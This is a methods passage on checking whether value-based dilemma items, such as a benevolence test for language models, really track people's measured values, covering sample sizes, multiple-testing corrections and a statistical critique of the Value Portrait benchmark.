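For most studies, the best plan is to give the questionnaire first and the items a week or two later. The researcher usually needs the scores early anyway, to find enough holders. The delay lets any priming fade and makes it harder for people to remember what they said about themselves, but some participants drop out. In the mouse experiment described below, 15 of 208 students did not return after a similar interval, and people recruited online, who are not earning course credit, may well drop out more often.

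If everything has to happen in one session, the researcher can randomly give half the people the questionnaire first and half the items first, then compare the gap between holders and comparison people across the two orders. This needs a large sample. If each order has 100 holders, of whom about 70% choose the keyed answer, and 100 comparison people, of whom about 50% do, the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of roughly 19 points, so an order effect big enough to ruin the item could easily go unnoticed.

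### Imaginary and real Saturdays

Ruth gives up nothing by saying that she would help. Moral psychologists have long asked whether people in such cases do what they say they would, and many studies in the field use "trolley problems", imaginary choices about harming one person to save several.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared imaginary choices with one that participants had reason to think was real. Students first rated the options in ten trolley-type dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they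 would do.

Of the students who imagined the choice, 34% declined to redirect the shock, compared with 16% of those who faced it in the laboratory. Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted the imagined choice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (where 1 means no association). The odds ratio for the laboratory choice was 1.35, which Bostyn and colleagues could not distinguish from no association. They concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behavior.

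That conclusion is too strong for the data. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the results and found no significant difference between the two associations (*p* = .32), but the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the comparison was inconclusive but pointed out that the laboratory group was large enough to reveal an association as strong as the one in the imagined version. Part of the difference may also come from people trying to be consistent within one sitting, because the students who imagined the choice did so straight after the ten dilemmas, whereas the others waited at least a week. The laboratory students were on average 55% certain that no shock would come, although leaving out the most sceptical ones did not change the results.

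The later experiment with shocks to people avoids the doubt about whether the harm was real. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports in its abstract that answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted the real choices across two studies with 794 participants. Bostyn's own article calls the connection "only very modest". Evans and Brandt also cite a meta-analysis of 82 studies in which a hypothetical measure of concern for others reliably predicted both real and imagined cooperation. This measure is closer to benevolence than trolley problems are. What people say they would do seems to give some information about what they do, but not enough to predict an individual's choice with much confidence.

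The percentages are less trustworthy. In FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues' *What we say and what we do* (2012), people could keep £20 or spend some or all of it to spare a stranger electric shocks. The 26 people who read a short description said they would keep an average of £1.53, but the 20 who believed the shocks and money were real kept an average of £12.52. The format probably accounts for some of the gap, because the written version asked for a single decision about the £20, while the real one let people reconsider over 20 separate payments. Still, the invented item involves the same conflict between one's own gain and someone else's welfare, and people in the study greatly overstated their generosity.

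People can be more or less willing to act when a choice is real than when it is hypothetical. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, describe their earlier experiment in which participants could save five Ugandan orphans from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. When the choice was hypothetical, 91% of British participants and 73% of Chinese participants said they would intervene, compared with 80% and 49% who did so when it was real. In the mouse experiment, more people intervened when the choice was real than said they would when it was hypothetical. A researcher therefore cannot correct hypothetical answers by subtracting a fixed number of percentage points.

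More detail in the item may help. FeldmanHall and colleagues also tried richer versions of the imaginary task, and the more closely the task resembled the real one, the more money people said they would keep. Fifteen people who met the other participant and felt a sample shock, but knew that the money and further shocks were imaginary, kept about as much as those in the real task. This suggests that the invented item should include how many hours the move will take and what the job is worth to the applicant. The model's version has to include these details too.

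Holders' hypothetical answers can show whether the answer key correctly predicts what holders say they would choose. This is a fair comparison for a model that answers written questions, because the model's answers are also hypothetical. However, hypothetical answers cannot show that a model behaves as kind people do. If a model manages a user's calendar and accepts or declines requests from friends, its developer would need evidence of what holders actually do.

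The gap between the groups may be accurate even if the keyed rates are too high. If 85% of holders and 50% of the comparison group say they would help, and both groups overstate by 20 points, the real rates are 65% and 30% and the gap is still 35 points. But holders may overstate more, because being kind matters more to how they see themselves, which would make the real gap smaller. A modest check is to give some participants a real choice between a £10 bonus for themselves and £15 for a close friend they name, then pay whichever they choose. If holders choose the friend no more often than the comparison group does, their generous answers about Saturday are less trustworthy.

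## Deciding whether an item passes

Suppose 70% of holders and 50% of the comparison group say they would help with the move. Whether that is a good result depends on how big a gap a sound item should produce. Values predict single acts rather weakly, so a researcher who expects 95% against 10% will reject almost every item, including the good ones.

### How strongly values predict behavior

The link between a value and behavior is stronger for some values than for others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies in which tradition and stimulation related strongly to the behaviors that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. The invented item sets two of these last four against each other. Benevolence may relate weakly to behavior because friends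 expect help from everybody, so people who care little about benevolence often help anyway.

Much of the evidence is people's reports of their own behavior. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, asked 703 people in Poland how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, such as washing dishes or going to a casino. About two weeks later they completed the 57-question PVQ. After adjustment for age and gender, no act correlated more strongly than .15, in either direction, with the caring part of benevolence. Donating money to charity, which an item's author might easily key as benevolent, correlated −.01. Tradition correlated more strongly with some acts, at .36 for saying a blessing at a meal and .33 for attending a religious service. The 209 acts came from an existing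 inventory that was not designed around values, so an author who writes an item to express benevolence should be able to exceed .15.

Ratings by somebody else avoid self-flattery. For *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2017), 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States reported their values and rated their own behavior and a partner's. The analysis distinguished nineteen kinds of behavior in both sets of ratings. Skimina and colleagues take the main lesson to be that behavior results from trade-offs between values. But a partner's rating still describes a pattern of conduct rather than the single choice that a value-decision item records.

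The closest evidence on how well values predict a single choice comes from an experiment in which 90 students divided money with a member of their group. Schwartz (1996), in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, reports correlations with cooperating of .38 for benevolence and −.37 for power. The six values he expected to matter together correlated .53 with the choice, accounting for 28% of its variance. Among students in the upper half on benevolence, 73% cooperated, compared with 38% in the lower half. Schwartz thinks single acts are hard to predict because so much depends on the situation, and he chose this game because it kept most other influences out. A written dilemma has some of the same advantage, since everybody faces the same situation. The sample was small, though, and the true correlation for benevolence could be from about .19 to .54.

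A correlation of .2 is a sensible figure to plan with for a benevolence item. It is higher than the correlations for everyday acts and at the bottom of the range for the money game. The figure may differ for other values or kinds of behavior. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of how values relate to prosocial and antisocial behavior, is one place to look for those figures.

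To see what .2 means in percentages, suppose that the benevolence scores follow a bell curve and that the chance of choosing the key rises steadily with the score. Then

group's keyed rate = overall keyed rate + correlation × spread of the choice × group's average score,

where the score is in standard deviations from the mean. The spread is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 when people split evenly. The top third on a bell curve averages 1.09 standard deviations above the mean. Its keyed rate is therefore 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.09, or 61%, and by the same sum the bottom third's is 39%.

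| Correlation between value and choice | Top third | Bottom third | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 55% | 45% | 11 points |
| .2 | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| .3 | 66% | 34% | 33 points |
| .4 | 72% | 28% | 44 points |

Even with a decent item, 39% of the most benevolent third still choose the application. The gap shrinks further if the comparison group is everyone outside the top third, because that group includes the people in the middle. About 45% of them would choose the keyed answer, which makes the gap 16 points. The gap also shrinks when most respondents choose the same option. If 90% of respondents help, a correlation of .2 gives a gap of only 13 points between the top and bottom thirds.

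These figures assume that the link is equally strong across the scale. Lee, Bardi and colleagues propose in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that it is stronger among people who give a value more importance. If they are right, one correlation for the whole sample understates how much high scorers differ from one another, so it is worth plotting the keyed rate against the score before relying on the table.

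### Discrimination and majority

A key can be right in two ways, which need separate tests. An item passes the discrimination test if holders choose the key more often than the comparison group does, and the majority test if most holders choose the key. An item can pass either test and fail the other, as these invented percentages show.

| | Most holders choose the key | Most holders reject the key |
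|---|---|---|
| Holders choose it more often than others do | 70% of holders, 50% of others | 45% of holders, 25% of others |
| Holders and others choose it about equally often | 96% of holders, 95% of others | 30% of holders, 30% of others |

The item on which 70% of holders and 50% of non-holders choose "help" passes both tests. A model that helps is doing what most holders say they would do, and the choice is also modest evidence of benevolence. If half the people in a group are holders, someone who chooses "help" has a 58% chance of being one (70 ÷ 120).

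With 45% and 25%, the same calculation gives 64%, so "help" is a slightly better sign of benevolence here than on the first item. But a developer who marks "help" as the right answer rewards a model for doing what most holders would not do. Reversing the key is worse, because 55% of holders and 75% of everyone else would finish the application. A model would then earn points for benevolence by giving the answer that is more common among less benevolent people. An item like this can still contribute to a total score if the researcher compares the model's total with people's totals rather than with the maximum score.

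Suppose that in the third item a friend only wants someone to hold a door open for a minute, and almost everyone chooses the key. The item passes the majority test but doesn't measure benevolence. Schwartz suggests that values may have little effect on behavior unless they conflict, because habit is enough in other situations. The author can make the favor longer, from a minute to an hour to a whole Saturday, until some of the comparison group refuse. The original version is still useful as a check on the model, because a model that chooses not to hold the door has probably misread the question.

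The last item, with 30% in both groups, fails both tests. People may be making the same choice for opposite reasons. Skimina and colleagues describe an earlier distinction between behaviors that express one value and "value-ambivalent" behaviors, which different people perform out of values on opposite sides of the circle. One person helps because he cares about his friend, and another because the friend's father owns a company. The two associations cancel, leaving a correlation near zero. People may also not connect the act with the value at all. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* cites research by Maio in which a value failed to predict acts that were untypical of it, and which acts are typical can differ between social groups. For example, carrying a friend's boxes may be an unusual way to show affection where everybody hires movers.

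Sometimes the comparison group chooses the keyed answer more often than people who hold the value do. The item writer may have keyed the wrong answer, but should test the reversed key on new people before using it.

### The results for the invented item

Say that the researcher gives the Saturday dilemma to 200 holders and 200 comparison people, with these results.

| | Help | Finish the application | Total |
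|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Comparison group | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The keyed rates are 70% and 50%, a difference of 20 percentage points. Another 400 people would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error says how different. For two separate groups it is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200) = 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 11 to 29 points.

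The odds ratio is another measure of the same gap. The odds of helping are 140 to 60 among holders, or 2.33, and 100 to 100 in the comparison group, or 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.33, with an interval from about 1.5 to 3.5. Holders are 1.4 times as likely to help, not 2.33 times, since 70% is 1.4 times 50%.

The correlation between being a holder and choosing "help" comes from the same four numbers:

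(140 × 100 − 60 × 100) ÷ √(200 × 200 × 240 × 160) = 0.20.

The totals for the two options are 240 and 160. This correlation depends on whom the researcher recruited, so it is only loosely comparable to one based on the full range of benevolence scores.

Only the holders' choices count toward the majority test. The interval around their 70% is about 64% to 76%, entirely above half, so the item passes. The 60 holders who would finish the application are a large minority, and their reasons may still reveal a problem with the key.

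It helps to set a minimum gap, such as 10 points, and record it with the key before anyone answers. With enough people, a two-point gap can be statistically significant, but an item with a gap that small is useless for telling whether a model is benevolent. The invented item just clears the 10-point minimum, because its interval starts at 10.6. That minimum is a judgment, like the thresholds in published tests, and a researcher who plans to add many items together can set a lower one.

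A wide interval should lead to a third verdict, "undecided". In the earlier example, 85% of holders and 84% of the comparison group would help. With 200 people in each group, the interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 8 points, which rules out a gap of 10 points, so the item fails. With 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about −13 to 15 points, which doesn't rule out a 10-point gap, so the item is undecided. Reporting both results as "no significant difference" would hide this distinction.

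### How many people to ask

The researcher can work out in advance how many people a study needs. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that a study has an 80% chance of finding a difference of the expected size. If *a* is the expected keyed rate among holders, *b* the rate in the comparison group and *m* the average of the two, the number needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)².

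The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of *p* < 0.05, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For 70% against 50%, *m* is 0.60 and the bracketed terms are 1.36 and 0.57. The square of their sum is about 3.72, and dividing that by 0.04, the squared difference between the two proportions, gives 93 people per group.

The expected gap affects the required sample size far more than anything else in the formula, because it is squared. To detect a difference of 60% against 50%, the study needs about 390 people per group. If the planning figure of .2 holds, the expected split between the top third and everyone else is 61% against 45%, which requires about 150 per group.

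The majority test needs its own sample size calculation. If 70% of all holders would choose the key, a sample of 50 holders is enough to show that a majority would, but if only 60% would, the researcher needs about 194. With 93 holders, the researcher would often be unable to decide whether an item at 60% passes, even when the gap between the groups is clear.

### A hundred items at once

A test for language models may have 100 items or more. If none of them were related to benevolence, about five would still show a difference at *p* below 0.05, two or three of them in the direction the author predicted. The author could publish just those two or three items as a short test that appears validated.

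The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of items. With 100 items, each needs a *p*-value of 0.0005 or less, and the chance of passing even one worthless item stays at or below 5%. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 3.48, and the number of people needed to detect a difference between 70% and 50% rises from 93 to about 222 per group. For 60% against 50%, it rises to more than 900. The invented item's *p*-value is about 0.00005, so it would pass, but the researcher had some luck. With 200 people per group and true rates of 70% and 50%, an item has a 98% chance of passing when tested alone but only a 73% chance when tested as one of 100. Few people will answer 100 dilemmas carefully, and if each person answers 20, the study needs five samples of 444 people.

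Controlling the false-discovery rate is less demanding. The researcher caps the expected share of worthless items among those that pass, say at 5%. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the most widely used method, the researcher ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit. With 100 items, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest, 0.005 for the tenth and 0.02 for the fortieth. The researcher finds the last item in the ranking that meets its limit and passes that item and all those before it. If 40 items pass, on average no more than about two should be worthless. A few worthless items are tolerable when the items form a total score, but Bonferroni is safer when a developer means to draw conclusions from single items.

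In the Polish survey, the ten acts that correlated most strongly with caring included writing poetry, avoiding casinos and using public transportation. Their correlations were .10 to .15 in size, and some were negative. With 703 people and 209 acts, chance alone should produce about two correlations of that size or larger. So some of the ten are probably really related to caring, but nobody can tell from these data which ones are there by chance.

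With either correction, the items that pass still look better than they are. Suppose an item's true rates are 60% in one group and 50% in the other, and the study has 100 people per group. The observed gap has to reach about 14 points to be significant, so the item can pass only in a sample where the gap is larger than the true 10 points. Skimina and colleagues added up each value's ten strongest acts and found an average correlation of .32 between the sum and the value. They picked the acts and calculated the sums with the same 703 people, so a new sample would almost certainly give a lower figure.

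The remedy is to test the surviving items on people whose answers weren't used to choose them. The researcher can recruit a second sample or set aside half of the first one at the start, without looking at its answers. The Bonferroni threshold is less strict in the second round, at 0.0017 for 30 surviving items compared with 0.0005 in the first. The keyed rates from this round are the ones to publish. If the invented item's gap falls from 20 points to 13 in the new sample, the item still separates the groups, and 13 is the better estimate of the gap.

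### Adjusting for age, religion and other differences

Logistic regression lets a researcher adjust for several covariates at once. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of choosing the key:

log odds of helping = constant + *B* × holder + *C* × age + *D* × religious,

where "holder" is 1 for a holder and 0 for anyone else. With no covariates, the invented item gives a constant of 0, because the comparison group's odds are 1, and a *B* of 0.85, which is the logarithm of 2.33. With covariates, *B* compares a holder with a comparison person of the same age and religion. If it drops from 0.85 to 0.20 when religion enters the equation, most of the item's apparent success came from religion, subject to the earlier warning that religion may be partly an effect of people's values.

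Odds ratios have an awkward property that can mislead here. Suppose half the people in each group have bad backs.

| | Holders who help | Others who help | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy backs | 90% | 75% | 3 |
| Bad backs | 50% | 25% | 3 |
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 2.33 |

Bad backs are equally common in both groups, so they cannot explain any of the gap. Adjusting for them still raises the odds ratio from 2.33 to 3, which a reader could mistake for a stronger effect of benevolence. The gap in percentage points stays at 20, the average of the 15-point and 25-point gaps. The researcher should therefore convert the adjusted results back into percentages, using the regression to predict what share of the sample would help if everyone held the value and what share would if nobody did.

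The same equation can use each person's benevolence score instead of the holder label, to account for differences within each group. Adding the achievement score then shows whether the item detects care for friends, lack of ambition or both.

### Whether the other values fall into place

Schwartz's circle allows a stricter check than comparing two groups, because it predicts how all ten values should relate to the choice. According to Schwartz, neighboring values should have similar correlations with any behavior, and the correlations should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, from the value that most favors the behavior to the one that most opposes it.

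The results of the money game fit these rules closely. Benevolence had a correlation of .38 with cooperating. Going one way from benevolence, the correlations were .32 for universalism, .06 for self-direction, −.08 for stimulation, nearly −.2 for both hedonism and achievement, and −.37 for power. Going the other way, they were .12 for conformity, .01 for tradition and −.08 for security. A general wish to look good would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

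The check can also show that a plausible key is wrong. The European Social Survey (2023), in its document on human values, says churchgoing might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The Polish data mostly fit this. Attending a service correlated .33 with tradition, .15 with societal security and .11 with obeying rules, and it correlated −.20 with hedonism, −.13 with stimulation and −.12 with freedom of action. But it correlated only .06 and .08 with the two parts of benevolence, so an item writer could reasonably key the act to tradition but would be mistaken to key it to benevolence.

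For the Saturday dilemma, the item's author should write down the expected order of values before collecting answers. Benevolence should come first, and achievement, rather than power, should probably come last because the alternative to helping is a job application. Schwartz allows for this because the details of a behavior decide which goals it affects most, and the first and last values need not lie exactly opposite each other. If the item mentioned that the applicant was about to run out of money, security would also count against helping.

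A researcher shouldn't require all ten correlations to fall in the predicted order. With 400 people, each correlation has a margin of about .10 either way, so .20 for benevolence and .14 for universalism are too close to tell apart. A reasonable minimum is to pass the rougher check described earlier, on benevolence, achievement and the values off to the side. The researcher can also correlate the ten observed figures with the ten predicted ones and report how well the whole pattern matches.

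Two things can make the pattern look better than it is. First, subtracting each person's mean from their scores usually weakens positive correlations and strengthens negative ones, as Skimina and colleagues note, so part of the negative figure for achievement may come from the subtraction. They consider this effect desirable because it reflects trade-offs between values, but they also publish the raw-score results, which is good practice. Second, if the researcher selected holders for ranking benevolence above achievement, the two values will be opposed in the sample whatever the item is like, so the check works best on people recruited from the whole range of scores.

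A valid item can fail to correlate with the choices it should predict. Schwartz and Marina Barnea compared the values of 769 Israeli voters with the parties they had voted for. Most of the values correlated as predicted with how liberal the parties were on civil liberties and religion. Voters who rated security highly were expected to choose less liberal parties, but security had no significant association. Schwartz attributes this to Israelis of every party rating security unusually high because of the country's situation. When nearly everyone in a sample rates a value near the top, the ratings vary too little to predict their choices. This could easily happen with benevolence in a sample of nurses.

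### Adding weak items together

Twenty items that each correlate .2 with benevolence can together be a fairly good guide to a person's values, even though any one of them is a poor guide. If each item correlates .2 with benevolence and .1 with every other item, and the researcher scales every item to a variance of 1, the calculation has three steps.

1. The covariance between the value and the total is 20 × 0.2, or 4.
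2. The variance of the total is 20 for the items themselves plus 0.1 for each of the 20 × 19 ordered pairs, which makes 58. Its square root is 7.6.
3. The correlation between the value and the total is 4 ÷ 7.6, or about .53.

Adding up the answers works because the accidents that affect one answer, such as a bad back or a dislike of driving vans, mostly don't affect the others. They partly cancel, while the small influence of benevolence builds up. Each extra item helps less as the test gets longer. Five items give a correlation of .38, ten give .46 and forty give .57, and no number of items would raise it above .63.

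That ceiling exists because the items share something besides benevolence. If the value were the only thing connecting them, two items that each correlate .2 with it would correlate just .04 with each other, and the total score from twenty such items would correlate .67 with the value. The rest of the .1 correlation between items might come from a wish to look kind or a habit of choosing the less selfish-sounding option. If the items correlated .3 with one another, the total would correlate only .35 with the value. Test developers often present high correlations among items as a strength, but they don't help when they come from something other than the value. Varying the situations helps more, because answers to twenty requests to carry furniture would all depend partly on whether the person has a bad back, while answers about a mixture of moves, hospital visits, loans and late-night phone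 calls would have fewer such influences in common.

In the Polish survey, the sum of the ten acts most closely tied to caring correlated .31 with caring, about double the correlation for the best single act. Part of that gain comes from choosing the acts in the same sample used to calculate the correlation.

A test's total score can correlate well with a value even when some items are keyed backwards. Suppose three of the twenty keys are backwards, so that those items correlate −.2 with benevolence and −.1 with the correctly keyed items. The total still correlates .46 with benevolence, which many researchers would accept. So the test author should check the direction of every item's gap, even when no single item has to reach significance.

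Adding items together also doesn't help them pass the majority test. With twenty evenly split items that each correlate .2 with benevolence, the top third averages about 12 keyed answers and the bottom third about 8, the same 61% and 39% as on one item. The total ranks people better only because chance affects it less. If every item were like the one where 45% of holders and 25% of others choose the keyed answer, holders would average 9 out of 20 and the others 5. The total would separate the groups well, but a model that scored 20 would choose the keyed answer more than twice as often as the holders it was supposed to resemble.

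## How published tests for language models were checked

Value Portrait, a test that Han and colleagues published in 2025, takes its labels from people whose values the researchers measured. Many other tests use annotators or a language model to label the value a text expresses. Value Portrait is therefore the clearest example of how checking against people's own values works in practice and where it can go wrong.

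### How Value Portrait works

Han and colleagues started with 104 real questions, taken in equal numbers from two collections of messages to chatbots, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question, 520 in all. The researchers then asked 681 people "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?", with the same six options as the PVQ, and about 46 people rated each reply. The raters filled in the 21-question PVQ last so that it wouldn't influence their ratings.

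For each reply, the researchers correlated the ratings with the raters' scores on each of the ten values. They counted correlations above .3 or below −.3 with *p* below 0.05. In one example, a stepfather asks whether he was wrong to make a seven-year-old finish a level of a video game. The reply warns that forcing the boy could backfire and suggests letting him learn from the consequences of quitting. Ratings of this reply correlated .32 with benevolence, .30 with universalism and −.32 with achievement, which roughly fits Schwartz's circle.

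A model answers the same similarity question about the replies. Its benevolence score is its average rating of the replies that correlate positively with benevolence, minus its average rating of all replies.

The raters never choose between two options, so these correlations are relevant to the discrimination test but not the majority test. A reply could get the benevolence label even if most benevolent people rated it "not like me", as long as everyone else rated it even lower.

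### How many of the labels are accidents

With 520 replies and ten values, there are 5,200 correlations. If no reply were related to any value, about 5% of the correlations, or 260, would still have a *p*-value below 0.05. With 46 raters, requiring a correlation above .3 is slightly stricter, and about 220 would pass.

| | Expected if no reply were related to any value | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations beyond .3 in either direction | 220 to 260 | 549 |
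| Positive correlations, which the scoring uses | 110 to 130 | 286 |

The figure of 286 comes from a follow-up by the same group, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*.

The test produced more than twice as many correlations as chance would, so many of the labels are probably real. But around 40% of the labels used in scoring could be accidental, and Han and colleagues apply no correction for multiple testing in the main text or appendices. With 46 raters, a Bonferroni correction for 5,200 tests would require a correlation of about .59, but the strongest of the eight examples in their appendix is .53. Even the less demanding false-discovery procedure is normally set to limit accidental labels to 5%.

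The number of accidental labels could also be well above or below the expected figure. Each person rated about 35 replies, and people's scores on different values are related, so accidental correlations tend to occur together.

Accidental labels make models look more alike than they are. A model's average rating of randomly chosen replies should be close to its overall average, so those replies add roughly zero to its score once the overall average is subtracted. If 40% of the benevolence labels are accidental, a model that would score +1.0 on the genuine ones will score about +0.6.

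The sample is also smaller than its stated purpose requires. Han and colleagues chose it to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3. The usual two-sided formula for the number of people needed to detect a correlation *r* is

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))]² + 3.

A study needs 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3. With 46 people, this study had about a 53% chance, and it had an 80% chance only for correlations of about .4 or higher. So the test probably missed nearly half of the replies whose true correlation is .3, and the measured correlations of many that passed are probably too high.

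### People who agree with everything

Some labels may be wrong for a reason that correcting for multiple testing would not fix. In one example, a person asks what to do about feeling lonely, and the reply suggests contacting family, old friends or colleagues. Ratings of this reply correlated −.34 with benevolence, .37 with power and .49 with achievement, although most annotators would presumably call it benevolent. Ratings of a bland definition of love and of a remark about the appeal of tall women also correlated positively with power and negatively with benevolence. These three examples, out of eight in the appendix, have little content in common.

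People who prize power may really think this way, but a habit of agreeing could produce the same pattern. Someone who answers "like me" to every PVQ portrait scores near zero on every value once the researcher subtracts that person's mean rating. Most people score well above zero on benevolence and probably below zero on power, so a score near zero is low for benevolence and high for power. If people with this habit also answer "like me" to every reply, all the replies will tend to correlate positively with power and negatively with benevolence.

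Han and colleagues subtract a model's average rating when they score it, but they don't describe doing the same for the human ratings. Subtracting each rater's average before calculating the correlations would remove most of this effect.

### Evidence from the circle and from other raters

Han and colleagues offer the circular structure of values as evidence that their labels are sound. Many replies correlated with more than one value. Two values that correlated with a reply in the same direction were on average 1.59 steps apart on the circle, while two that correlated in opposite directions were 3.54 steps apart. Two values picked at random from a circle of ten would be 2.8 steps apart on average.

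A reply with several labels isn't necessarily a bad item. The PVQ's questions each correlated with 2.62 values on average in the same data, and the theory predicts such overlaps. But the circular pattern in these overlaps is weak evidence against chance, because the value scores themselves are correlated. A reply that correlates with benevolence by accident will also tend to correlate with universalism in the same direction and with power in the opposite one, so even random ratings would produce a circular pattern. To use the pattern as evidence, the researchers would need to shuffle the value profiles among the raters, repeat the analysis many times, and show that the real pattern is stronger than the shuffled ones.

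The reported reliability does not show that the items are valid either. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items is answered, ranged from .76 to .96 for the ten values, but Han and colleagues calculated it from models' answers, and some models tend to agree more than others. On the personality items, for which the paper gives unadjusted ratings, one version of Mistral Small averaged about 2 and Qwen Max about 4. Differences like these can make the answers to almost any set of items look consistent.

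The best evidence for the labels comes from Song and colleagues, who used the same human data. They divided the participants into five groups, estimated the correlations from four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The participants left out gave higher ratings to replies whose associated values matched their own profiles, with a permutation *p*-value of .001. The correlations as a whole therefore help predict the ratings of people whose data weren't used to estimate them. This doesn't show which of the 286 labels arose by chance, and the effect could be modest despite the very small *p*-value.

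Song and colleagues also measured the values of eight open-weight models in two ways. They gave each model the PVQ, and they calculated how likely it was to generate each Value Portrait reply. The two methods ranked a model's values quite differently, with average correlations of .31 for the 40-question PVQ and .28 for the 21-question version. Rankings from the two PVQ versions correlated at .74 with each other. The researchers conclude that questionnaire scores are a poor guide to how models respond to ordinary requests. They may well be right, but accidental labels in Value Portrait would also lower the agreement between the methods.

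### Replies written to express a value

Before settling on their final method, Han and colleagues tried telling GPT-4o that it was deeply guided by a certain value and having it answer questions accordingly. Only 9 of 80 replies correlated with the intended value. For example, when told to value power and asked the question about loneliness, GPT-4o recommended joining "influential circles" to raise one's social standing. The researchers found this forced, exaggerated and hard for real people to identify with.

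The result of 9 matches out of 80 supports the worry that models write caricatures of people who hold a value, but less strongly than it appears to. If 46 people rated each reply, about two replies would match by chance, and only about 40 would match even if all 80 had a true correlation of .3 with their intended value. A typical true correlation of .12 would produce roughly nine matches. GPT-4o's replies therefore seem to have expressed the intended values, but only faintly.

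The researchers then asked GPT-4o for five contrasting replies to each question without naming any value. About 70% of these replies correlated with at least one value, compared with 59% for the first method. The 9 out of 80 figure isn't comparable because the new replies had no intended value to match. Chance alone could make about a third of replies correlate with at least one of ten values.

### The recheck of ValueNet and FULCRA

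In a small recheck of two older datasets, people's own answers supported very few of the published value labels. Han and colleagues took 20 items from each dataset and had 40 people answer each item. ValueNet items are short descriptions of actions, and people said whether they would do or say the same. FULCRA items are conversations with an AI, and people rated how likely they were to respond as the AI did. The answers correlated with the labelled value for one ValueNet item and two FULCRA items. One action, buying someone gifts from Amazon Prime, was labelled universalism but correlated negatively with it.

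With 40 people per item, even an item with a valid label has less than a 50% chance of passing. The table shows how many of 20 items would pass on average if every item had the same true correlation with its labelled value.

| True correlation | Items expected to pass out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| .1 | 2 |
| .2 | 5 |
| .3 | 9 |

One or two passes out of 20 make it very unlikely that the labels typically correlate .3 with people's values. But there are two possible explanations for so few passes. All the labels might be right but correlate only about .1 with people's answers, similar to the results of the Polish survey of everyday acts. Or three labels in 20 might correlate .3 and the rest be wrong, which would also produce about two passes.

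Han and colleagues also report that 9 ValueNet items and 11 FULCRA items correlated with some value, usually not the labelled one. Because each item was compared with ten values, chance alone could produce up to eight such items in each set. Most of these correlations could therefore be due to chance, and they are weak evidence of what the labels should have been. Detecting a true correlation of .2 with 80% power would require about 194 people per item.

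### Steering GPT-4o toward benevolence

Han and colleagues used Value Portrait to score 44 models available in early 2025. Most scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on tradition, power and achievement. The researchers also used system prompts to tell GPT-4o that it held one of the ten values, and included a definition of that value. When the prompt named universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, the score for that value rose more than any other. When it named benevolence, the benevolence score rose by only 0.11 points, while the security score rose by 1.08. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence.

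Another explanation, suggested by their own tables, is that adding any profile changes the scores, perhaps because the model stops answering as a helpful assistant. They also gave GPT-4o 25 one-line profiles describing a person's gender, age, politics, education, race, religion or income. All 25 lowered its benevolence score, by an average of 0.45 points, and raised its security score, by an average of 0.33. Even telling GPT-4o that it was 20 to 39 years old lowered benevolence by 0.35.

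When the baseline was a typical profile rather than no profile, the instruction to value benevolence raised the benevolence score by about 0.56 points and the security score by about 0.75. Security still rose more, but the instruction no longer looks ineffective. The security labels may also be part of the problem. Telling GPT-4o to value security raised its security score by only 0.56, about half as much as telling it to value benevolence did. A researcher should check which replies carry the security label before attributing the result to the model's understanding of benevolence.

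### Left-wing and right-wing personas

Han and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's political personas with 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. They report that the model greatly exaggerated the differences between left and right, for example in hedonism and stimulation. The table shows the left-wing score minus the right-wing score for all ten values.

| Value | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
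| Hedonism | +0.03 | +0.74 |
| Stimulation | +0.07 | +0.39 |
| Self-direction | +0.17 | +0.53 |
| Universalism | +0.37 | +0.44 |
| Benevolence | +0.19 | −0.18 |
| Tradition | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| Conformity | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Power | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Achievement | −0.06 | −0.41 |
| Security | −0.15 | −0.42 |

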